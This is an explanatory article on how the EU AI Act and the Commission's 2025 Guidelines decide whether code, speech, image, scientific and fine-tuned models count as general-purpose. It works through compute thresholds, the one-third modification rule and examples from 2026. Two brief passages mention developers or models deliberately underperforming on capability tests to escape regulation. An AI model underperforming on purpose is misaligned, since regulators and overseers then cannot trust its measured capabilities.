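# Which specialised, scientific and distilled AI models count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act

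## What is a general-purpose AI model in EU law, and why does the label matter?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It dates from 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, a credit scorer or software that sorts job applications. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the trained components on which many such products run, and places duties on the companies and institutions that supply them. Suppliers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short) have further duties, meant to address the risk of large-scale harm.

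The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are clearly general-purpose AI models. The classification is less clear for models that do one kind of task very well, such as writing code, cloning voices, generating video or predicting how a stretch of DNA continues, and for small models that have learned from large ones. Whether these models count depends on a one-sentence definition in Article 3, a few explanatory paragraphs in the preamble, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025; "the Guidelines").

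### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of an architecture and a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. An AI system is that core together with the parts that let someone use it. ai-act-law.eu's copy of recital 97 gives a user interface as an example of such a part, and classes models as essential components of systems, not as systems in their own right. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts read the articles in their light, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself or override an article.)

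The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned practices such as social scoring, and the next covers high-risk uses such as exam scoring or robot-assisted surgery. Many systems at the lowest level have no obligations under the Act. In its answers to stakeholders, the Commission repeats an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of all AI systems would be unregulated.

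The Act's rules for models depend on what a model can do, whatever its supplier sells it for. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". According to JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*, the Act has no specific rules for other models. The provider of a model outside the definition therefore has no obligations for the model itself, however capable it is. If a company builds the model into a hiring tool, the rules for hiring tools apply to the tool. If the model's weights are only offered for download, with no product built around them, the Act may impose no rules on them.

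This arrangement came late in the drafting. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in commentaries for the policy programme Aspen Digital, trace it to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. The Commission had based its April 2021 proposal on the intended purpose of each system, an approach that did not suit a technology with many shifting purposes. Parliament then proposed public disclosures for all "foundation models", a near-synonym for general-purpose AI models. The Council, worried about young European firms, wanted self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission proposed a tiered scheme with heavier burdens for the most capable models, and the final text is also tiered. The negotiators were responding to chatbots, which probably partly explains why the definition fits a protein model so awkwardly.

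### The definition in Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition also refers to training on a large amount of data with self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting hidden or upcoming parts of its training data, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Because this reference begins with "including where", self-supervised training is a typical case and not a condition.

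A provider's duties apply however it releases a model and whether or not it charges for it. Recital 97 lists software libraries, downloads, physical copies and APIs (the interfaces through which other programs call a model) as ways to place a model on the market. Article 3(3) defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. Models used for research, development or prototyping are exempt only until the developer places them on the market, when the duties start.

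None of these conditions comes with a measure. It is unclear how many tasks count as a wide range, or whether predicting a protein's structure and designing a new protein are one task or two. Lenhart and colleagues find it curious that even the Guidelines don't explain "competently". The condition about downstream integration rules out few useful models, since most can be built into several products. In practice, classification depends mainly on generality and the range of tasks, and it is hard to say how a model could have one without the other.

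Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision at scale on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks competently (text from ai-act-law.eu). This is a low threshold for a language model, and GPT-2 had already passed it in 2019. The recital does not restrict the kind of data, so read literally it would cover a two-billion-parameter model trained on a very large collection of genomes. But size is only one indication among others, and recitals are not legally binding, so a large but narrow model still fails the definition in Article 3(63).

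Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose AI model because they allow flexible generation of content, "such as in the form of text, audio, images or video". The words "such as" leave the list open, but it names only familiar media and nothing resembling a DNA sequence or a weather map.

The European Commission built on both recitals in its indicative criterion, under which a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs on numbers with a fractional part. The figure is the total for all of training (the training compute), not a speed. Training compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, which is how the Commission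 converted a billion parameters into a compute threshold.

### What providers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has four basic duties under Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that implements these rules) and national authorities on request;
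- to give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have reserved their rights;
- to publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. These duties concern record-keeping and disclosure. Article 53 requires a provider to document how it tested its model and what it found, but not to look for dangerous capabilities or reduce them.

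Some providers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have fewer obligations. A provider is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says such a provider also does not have to appoint a representative, and adds the condition that the provider does not monetise the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. A provider that publishes weights under a licence forbidding modification must still supply the full documentation. The exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models, whatever their licence.

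Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level arising at any stage of development or use. They must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can use to show that they comply, follows the same division. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the Code's transparency and copyright chapters as relevant to all providers, and its safety and security chapter as relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models.

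For a supplier near the edge of the definition, the label "general-purpose" by itself adds a fairly modest amount of paperwork. The larger effect is that the model can then become subject to Article 55.

### General-purpose first, systemic risk second

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, only a model that is already a general-purpose AI model can become a systemic-risk model, and it can do so in one of two ways.

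A general-purpose model may have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The law presumes this above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, a hundred times the figure in the indicative criterion. Under Recital 111, compute is one relevant approximation of capability, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. The compute count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset). Distillation, a related technique that matters for small models, trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. It may argue at the same time that the model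 still lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The other way is for the Commission to designate the model. It can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a general-purpose AI model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria in Annex XIII include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and its modalities (the kinds of data it takes in or produces). The annex names biological sequences as one example of a modality.

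Only a general-purpose AI model can be designated as having systemic risk, or presumed to have high-impact capabilities because of its training compute. Article 3(65) is consistent with this, since it defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.

A model's danger plays no part in the Article 3(63) test for whether it is general-purpose. Danger matters only under Article 51, which covers only models that pass that test. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the figure in Article 51, to train a model on genomes alone. The model can propose working variants of a virus but can do nothing outside genetics. If it fails the Article 3(63) test, the company has no duty under Chapter V to notify the Commission, evaluate the model or report incidents, and the Commission has no power to designate the model. Yet the supplier of a mediocre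 chatbot trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

In its Guidelines, the European Commission says that providers of general-purpose AI models have a special responsibility because many other companies build on these models and cannot meet their own obligations without understanding them. That is a good reason for the documentation duties in Article 53. It is a weaker reason for limiting the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 to the same models, because someone could misuse a narrow model directly, with no downstream company involved. Recital 111 links systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities", which the Act measures against those of the best general-purpose AI models. This is sensible for chatbots, since the most capable model is plausibly also the one that can do the most harm. Whether the same is true of specialised models is a factual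 question, but the Act settles it in advance, because a model must count as general-purpose before it can be classified as having systemic risk.

### Who decides, and since when

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission had announced that date on its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, and Euronews reported the change that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, did not change the wording of Articles 51 or 53.

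Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V, so its reading of Article 3(63) is important. The Guidelines set out that reading but do not bind providers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has nevertheless committed itself to basing its enforcement on the Guidelines, though it will assess each case individually and may revise them. A provider can therefore use them to predict fairly well what the Commission will do, but less well how a court would rule.

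Courts may not often examine the definition in Article 3(63). A provider that disputes a fine or a designation has a reason to sue, and its case could bring the definition before the Court. When the Commission takes no action on a model, its provider has no such reason, and few others would have the standing or the motive. An exclusion in the Guidelines for models near the edge of the definition could therefore last for years without a judge examining it.

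## How does the Commission tell a general model from a specialised one?

In Section 2.1 of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tries to supply the measure of generality that Article 3(63) lacks. It chose two criteria that developers know about their own models, the amount of computation used in training and the kinds of output the model produces, because it wanted a condition that even small companies could check easily. It decided against listing the tasks a general-purpose model must perform because these models have too many uses for a precise list.

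### The indicative criterion

The Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Language can be text (including code) or audio (including speech). A model that meets this criterion may still not count as general-purpose, and one that fails it may still count.

The European Commission gives language the main place because it believes a model that generates language can use it to store knowledge, reason and communicate. The Commission adds, without citing evidence, that no other kind of output gives a model such a broad set of abilities. The claim is plausible for everyday intellectual work, because people can describe almost any task in words, and a model that answers in words can at least attempt it.

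The Commission's argument for including language models rests on the variety of things they can do. It concedes that image and video generators typically have a narrower range of capabilities, but argues that they can produce pictures and clips varied enough to suit many tasks. The Guidelines leave open whether a large variety of outputs in another modality, such as protein sequences, would also be enough.

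### Estimating training compute

For a typical large language model, the Commission uses a common approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model takes in as units, and text that the model processes twice counts twice. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, at two operations and training as a whole at six. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter.

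One of the worked examples in the Guidelines' annex is a language model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (1.54 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP

This model exceeds the threshold by about two thirds. By the same formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text, and a model with ten billion parameters reaches it after about 1.7 trillion.

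A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. An image generator in the annex took 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. The Commission assumed the chips achieved 50% of that peak, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. In its April 2025 consultation draft, it had assumed 56% for what appears to be the same model and arrived at 1.2 × 10^23.

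Differences of this size are normal. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. A model with an estimate between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore be on either side of the threshold.

For the indicative criterion, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, not the wider cumulative total used for the systemic-risk threshold.

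The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP to match the billion parameters and large amount of data in recital 98, but its own reference models show that the match is loose. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which most people would call a large amount of data. It seems to satisfy the recital, but its training compute was only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the criterion. Another has only 600 million parameters but meets the criterion because training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

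### The rise from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP

The AI Office first proposed a threshold ten times lower. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened in April 2025, a model that could generate text or images was presumed general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, though the provider could rebut this with evidence. The AI Office based the figure on four reference models, three of which had used less than 10^23 FLOP (3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22 and 7.5 × 10^22).

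In a footnote to the final text, the European Commission says it raised the threshold because academic groups, research non-profits and other non-commercial actors had trained the smaller reference models only for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models that should be in scope. It removed the two smallest models and added six language models, all above 10^23 FLOP. But it kept the 3.8-billion-parameter model, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, in the annex, so its explanation doesn't account for all the evidence below the new threshold.

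The explanation is also based more on policy than on interpretation. The Act's exemption for research models ends on release, even if a university gives the model away, and under the definition a model is no less general because a non-profit trained it. There are good practical reasons to spare small developers the paperwork, but the Commission acted on them by choosing which models to treat as typical. Between April and July, it reversed its presumption that a text model trained with 3 × 10^22 FLOP was general-purpose, although what such a model could do had not changed.

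### The exception and the nine examples

Paragraph 20 of the Guidelines allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has both qualities. This wording repeats the Act's definition, so a provider who relies on an exception must still work out whether its model fits that definition, which the criterion was supposed to settle. The Commission had little choice but to allow exceptions, because non-binding guidelines cannot replace a statutory definition with a numerical threshold.

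The Commission illustrates the test with one example of a model in scope (a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text) and nine examples of models out of scope.

| What the model is trained for | Training compute (FLOP) | Does it meet the criterion, according to the Commission? | Ground for exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language, without competence at a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | Too little compute |
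| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | Modality |
| Weather patterns or physical systems | 10^24 | No | Modality |
| Transcribing speech | 10^24 | Yes | Narrow tasks |
| Generating speech from text | 10^24 | Yes | Narrow tasks |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | Narrow tasks |
| Filling in missing parts of images | 10^24 | Yes | Narrow tasks |
| Generating music from text prompts | 10^24 | Yes | Narrow tasks |
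| Generating sound effects | 10^24 | Yes | Narrow tasks |

For the first three models, the Commission adds that a narrow range of tasks confirms the result. For the other six, the narrow range of tasks is the only ground and overrides the criterion, so the supposed exception decides two thirds of the list.

"Exceptionally" may still be the right word, since the Commission presumably picked difficult cases on purpose. According to The Stack, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models with that much training compute, and another 126 that might have it. If most of them are ordinary chatbots and text models, the criterion will classify most of them correctly. But for a specialised model that generates text, speech or images, the classification effectively depends on the exception alone. Compute hardly affects the result, since all six of the Commission's examples have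 ten times the required amount and none counts as general-purpose.

The Commission is less clear about how it decides that a model is narrow. In each of its six cases, it describes the model as "trained specifically for" some task and says the model is not general-purpose if it can competently do only that task. It gives no minimum number of tasks and doesn't say what evidence a provider should produce. Training a model for a specific task is also not enough to make it narrow. In an earlier Q&A, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission said that a model developed or fine-tuned to be particularly good at a specific task can still be general, and that a single modality can be enough for generality if it is flexible enough. A provider who follows both documents therefore has to show that its model can't competently do other tasks, which is much harder than showing what it was trained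 for.

The Commission gives no example of the opposite exception, a model that doesn't meet the criterion but still counts as general-purpose. The AI Office gave one in April. It was a model trained only on speech, so it fell outside the presumption for text and images, but benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks) showed that it could perform a range of tasks similar to that of text models. The final criterion covers speech, so this model now meets it, and the Commission did not replace the example. Someone who believes that a DNA model is broad enough to count can rely only on the wording of paragraph 20.

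The two image-editing examples also contradict the criterion, which covers text-to-image generation. A model that sharpens photographs and a basic model that repairs damaged pictures both take in an image and return an image, with no text involved. The European Commission nevertheless reasons that both can "generate images" and therefore meet the criterion. This reasoning fitted the April draft, which already included the sharpening example, because the presumption then covered models that generate "text and/or images". The Commission seems to have narrowed the criterion without rewriting that example, then applied the same reasoning to the new repair example.

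Both models are out of scope either way, so the mistake doesn't affect them, but it could affect a broad image generator that works from sketches or other pictures instead of text. The criterion places such a model outside the definition by default, so it would need the upward exception, while the reasoning in the examples places it inside by default. The wording of the criterion should probably prevail, since the examples are only meant to illustrate it. On that reading, four of the nine examples fail the criterion because of their modality, and only four depend on the exception for narrow models.

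### Is compute a good test?

The best argument for the Commission's test is that developers can apply it early and with little effort. They can estimate compute while planning a training run, before there is a model to examine. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check the figure without access to trade secrets, for instance through the companies that rent out the chips. They also point out that training runs that use more compute cost more, so a threshold places the burden on developers with money. And while a company could escape regulation based on an ability test by making its model perform badly, it cannot easily reach the same abilities with much less compute using the methods available at the time.

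Some of those who would have to comply also accept compute as a stopgap. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German Bundestag's lobby register, supports it as an imperfect proxy "for now". The paper argues that the volume of training data would be a worse measure, because performance depends on the data's quality, and that providers must track compute for other purposes under the Act anyway. It also asks for an optional alternative based on capabilities.

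Compute measures a model's scale rather than its breadth, which is what Article 3(63) is about. A developer can use 10^24 FLOP to train a model on every subject on the internet or only on chess. The second half of the criterion, on modalities, is meant to correct for this, but it does so only roughly, because a transcription model produces text just as a chatbot does.

Erben and colleagues wrote about the systemic-risk threshold, and much of their case for compute applies less well at 10^23 FLOP. They recommend compute thresholds for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but advise against using them to track a particular level of capability over time. The indicative criterion uses compute for that second purpose, since it is supposed to mark the level at which a model becomes general. On their reading of the evidence, compute correlates weakly with average performance across many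 tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. They cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of the original compute.

Training methods also improve, so the same abilities need less compute each year. A fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP will therefore miss more and more models whose abilities would have counted as broad when the Commission set it. Raising the figure tenfold in 2025 made this problem more pressing.

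The think tank CERRE's issue paper *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* objects more broadly to compute thresholds. According to a summary of the paper, they may lock in particular technologies and business models and may not reliably capture the level of risk. The point about risk is hard to dispute for the indicative criterion, but it is mostly an objection to the Act itself, because the definition the Commission had to interpret in section 2.1 does not mention risk.

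The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In April the AI Office said that benchmarks were still too immature to be reliable criteria. In the final text the Commission is slightly more open to benchmarks, saying it may take them into account in future if it considers this appropriate.

### Measuring generality directly

The most developed proposal for doing so also comes from work for the JRC. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from psychological theories of human intelligence. They take a list of 14 cognitive abilities and select four that they consider most relevant to the legal definition:

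- attention and search, meaning the ability to find relevant information;
- comprehension and expression, in language or another medium that carries meaning;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The next step is to test a model on more than 16,000 tasks from existing benchmarks. A language model uses detailed written rubrics to rate how much each task demands of every ability. The tested model's score for an ability is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. To measure each ability separately, the procedure leaves out tasks that demand more of some other ability. The last step combines the scores, either by requiring their average to reach a cut-off or by requiring a pass in, say, three of the four areas.

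Burden and colleagues deliberately leave the cut-off to the authorities, but they show how different choices would affect 15 language models. Eight would count as general-purpose if the minimum average were 3.0, but only four if it were 4.0. They suggest that 4.0 matches what experts and users would intuitively regard as general-purpose, and name OpenAI's GPT-4o as a model that meets it. However, their table gives GPT-4o an average of 3.90, just below that cut-off.

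These results are hard to reconcile with the Guidelines. A Llama model with one billion parameters, the size the Commission used to calibrate its threshold, scored 1.61, far below any cut-off the study treats as realistic. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 3.73 and would fail a cut-off of 4.0, although Erben and colleagues put its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 380 times the figure in the indicative criterion and above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, which had learned from a much larger one, passed with 4.13.

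This only partly shows that compute is a poor measure of generality, because the study's scores may not measure it very well either. Each score records how difficult a task a model can manage, so a model that is moderately good at everything fails. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 2.30, and its average barely changed under formulas that penalise uneven results, so it was about equally good in every area and failed because it lacked competence rather than breadth. Most of the models had similarly even results, so they differed mainly in how competent they were. The legal definition includes the word "competently", and the study assesses competence much better than the Guidelines do. But breadth is what separates a general model from a specialised one, and all 15 models tested were language models, with no transcription, music or protein models among them.

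The first step in the proposal by Burden and colleagues would help with specialised models even without the scores. It excludes any model that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, as speech or through a few worked examples. This tests what a user can ask of a model, whereas the Commission looks at the model's output. A transcription model produces language but cannot follow a request, so it would be excluded, as would the speech generator and the basic image-editing models. The music and sound-effects models would still need a judgement about breadth, because users can instruct them, though only within one field. As a first filter, this step fits the Commission's examples better than the Commission's own criterion does, and a developer could check it just as easily.

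The full procedure would take much more work. Burden and colleagues want to calibrate the difficulty levels against people, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a task at level 3. Measuring level 5 directly would take about 100,000 participants, so they propose to extrapolate from easier tasks. Evaluators would also have to prevent models from being trained on the test questions and developers from making their models underperform. Testing has to wait until a model exists, whereas its compute can be estimated in advance. And since the abilities come from research on human intelligence, the tests might miss the versatility of a model that can do many different tasks within biology but can't converse or do arithmetic.

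The shorter conference version, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, has the same basic design. Another study in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* uses statistics to condense results on many benchmarks into a few numbers. This method is meant to find the most capable general-purpose models for the systemic-risk tier, and it would not help to decide whether a model is general.

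For now, the most workable approach is probably to use a compute threshold to spare small developers, the check on instructions to remove single-task tools, and tests of ability only for models still in doubt. The Commission would still have to specify how many tasks make a wide range, a number that appears in neither the Guidelines nor the JRC studies.

### Has the Commission revised the Guidelines?

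The European Commission's page dates its guidelines on the scope of general-purpose AI to 18 July 2025, and it showed no revised version on 1 May 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a law firm's update from the summer of 2026, dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026. The year is probably a mistake, because the day and month match the original and the update describes no new content. The Commission may have revised the guidelines since May, but the update is weak evidence that it did.

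The Commission has said it will review the text when practical experience, technical change or a court ruling makes this necessary, and may then amend or withdraw it. Some of that experience will come from the AI Office's first formal requests for information under the Act, sent on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. They included requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. If any of these companies replies that its model is too narrow to count as general-purpose, the Commission will have to apply paragraph 20 to a real model, using evidence of what that model can do.

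## Do code models count?

Nearly all code models count as general-purpose. The European Commission treats code as a form of text, so a model that writes only Python still generates language under the indicative criterion and only has to meet the compute threshold. All but the smallest models meet it when trained on recent amounts of data. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives training data sizes of 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

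None of the Commission's nine examples of out-of-scope models is a code model, so it remains open whether some code models are narrow enough for the exception. It can also be unclear who is responsible when one company specialises another company's model.

### When a code model might be too narrow

Code models began as autocomplete. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes how they developed into assistants that respond to requests, and then into agents that work through a whole codebase on their own.

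A completion-only model takes in the code before and after a gap and predicts what belongs in the gap. It has not learned to follow a request, explain its answer or make a plan. The Commission's closest example is a model that fills in missing parts of images, and the provider of a completion-only model could reasonably cite it.

The parallel is imperfect, because code can express many more tasks than a patch of a photograph. A programmer can also steer a large completion model by writing a comment that describes the function they want, or by starting with a few worked examples. Burden and colleagues count worked examples as instructions, so such a model might pass their first filter. Whether it counts as general-purpose then depends on what else it does competently, which depends largely on its training data.

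Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, compared training mixtures on a model with seven billion parameters. Trained on code alone, the model scored 42.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and 23.8 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Trained on 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% maths, it scored 62.9 and 64.5. The team writes that this mixture did best overall, though in its table the code-only version was one or two points ahead on both coding measures. A developer can therefore keep a code model fairly broad with almost no loss of coding ability, and Hui and colleagues chose to do so. A developer that trains on code alone would have better evidence that its model is narrow.

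Models that follow instructions are much harder to exclude. Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding, but the model can edit files, run commands and search the web, and people use it to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs. Alibaba's Qwen team designed the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next to preserve general-purpose abilities and tested the model on general knowledge and reasoning as well as code (Qwen, 2026). A provider could still argue that all of this is one task, software engineering, since the Commission has never said how many tasks make a wide range. That argument is unlikely to succeed for a model that can discuss, plan and carry out almost anything a programmer does.

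### Three ways to make one

A company that trains a code model from scratch is its provider and counts the whole training run.

More often, a company takes its own general model and trains it further on code. The Commission's lifecycle rule treats the result as the same model, so the earlier training counts too. Alibaba, for example, made Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes by training existing models on 5.5 trillion more tokens, after the 18 trillion they had already been trained on. By the Commission's formula, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, took about 7 × 10^22 FLOP to train and falls below the criterion. The next, with 1.5 billion, took about 2.1 × 10^23 and meets it. The largest, with 32 billion, took about 4.5 × 10^24, less than half the systemic-risk threshold.

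The third way is for an outsider to train someone else's model further. The Act doesn't specify when this makes the outsider a provider, so the Commission had to.

### The one-third rule

In section 3.2 of the Guidelines, the European Commission reasons that a modifier should become a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction to treat large and small models alike, because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute.

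Sometimes the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure. It then uses a fixed value instead:

- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for an ordinary general-purpose model;
- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a systemic-risk model.

These values are for an original model that only just met the relevant threshold, so the rule is strict for a modifier who lacks information about that model.

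The new provider's duties cover only the modification. It documents what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary cover the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the new provider takes on the full safety duties and must notify the Commission.

Qwen2.5-Coder shows how the arithmetic works. Hui and colleagues used 5.2 trillion tokens of individual files and text, then about 300 billion tokens of longer code from whole repositories. The number of parameters stayed the same, so it cancels out, and the share of compute is simply the share of tokens:

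5.5 trillion ÷ 18 trillion ≈ 31%

Alibaba did this to its own model, so the rule did not apply. Another developer that had done the same would have fallen half a trillion tokens short of the one-third threshold and would have had no obligations under Chapter V for one of the strongest open code models of its time. That gap is smaller than the 30% error the Commission allows in compute estimates, so another good-faith estimate could have put that developer above the threshold.

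The outcome also depends on whether an outsider can estimate the original model's compute and on how long that model was trained, which have little to do with the modification. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the added training took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just under a third of the original's compute but 32 times the fixed value, so an outsider that could not estimate the original figure would have become a provider. Alibaba had trained its previous generation of models on 7 trillion tokens rather than 18 trillion, and the same code training would have been 79% of that smaller total. As companies train their general models for longer, outsiders can change them more without acquiring any duties.

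### Specialised models in use in 2026

*Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, selected the open-weight code models Qwen3-Coder-Next, Devstral-Small and GLM-4.7-Flash in July 2026, partly for their download numbers. Devstral-Small, from Mistral AI and All Hands AI, has 24 billion parameters and would pass 10^23 FLOP after training on only 0.7 trillion tokens.

The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-Coder-Next activates about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters, and GLM-4.7-Flash about 3 billion of its 30 billion. The Commission's formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so the right figure to use for these two is the number of active parameters. Each therefore needs about 5.6 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Qwen reports "trillions of tokens" for the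 specialisation stage of Qwen3-Coder-Next alone. If the general training before it matched Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens, the total is above 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the model meets the criterion. None of the three models is close to 10^25 FLOP. Devstral-Small would need about 69 trillion tokens to reach it, and the other two over 500 trillion each.

Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), a Cursor vice president said the base accounted for about a quarter of the final model's compute. By that estimate, the modification used about three times the original's compute, nine times what the one-third rule requires. For Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus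 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* gives Cursor's own share as 85%, or nearly six times the original's compute.

Some of that compute may not count, because the one-third rule includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Much of Cursor's training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the developer updates it according to the results. It is unclear whether the compute used to generate the attempts counts. But Composer 2 would still exceed one-third if slightly more than a ninth of Cursor's compute counted.

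It is also not quite obvious who modified the model. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot wrote that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks AI. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor here. But Moonshot credited the further training to Cursor, and Cursor sells the result under its own name, so Cursor is very probably the provider. In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third compute threshold, but this one did so within eight months.

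Security models are at the other extreme. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists Foundation-Sec-8B, made by training the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a further 5.1 billion tokens about cybersecurity. *RedSage* (2026) describes another model of that size, trained on a further 11.8 billion tokens. For comparison, *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, presents a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that took 40 GPU-days and about $2,000 to fine-tune. That is about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming the same chips and efficiency as the Commission did for one of its reference models.

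| Model | Original | Added training | Share of the original's compute | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Code training and reinforcement learning | About 570% | Yes |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Code training and reinforcement learning | About 300% | Yes |
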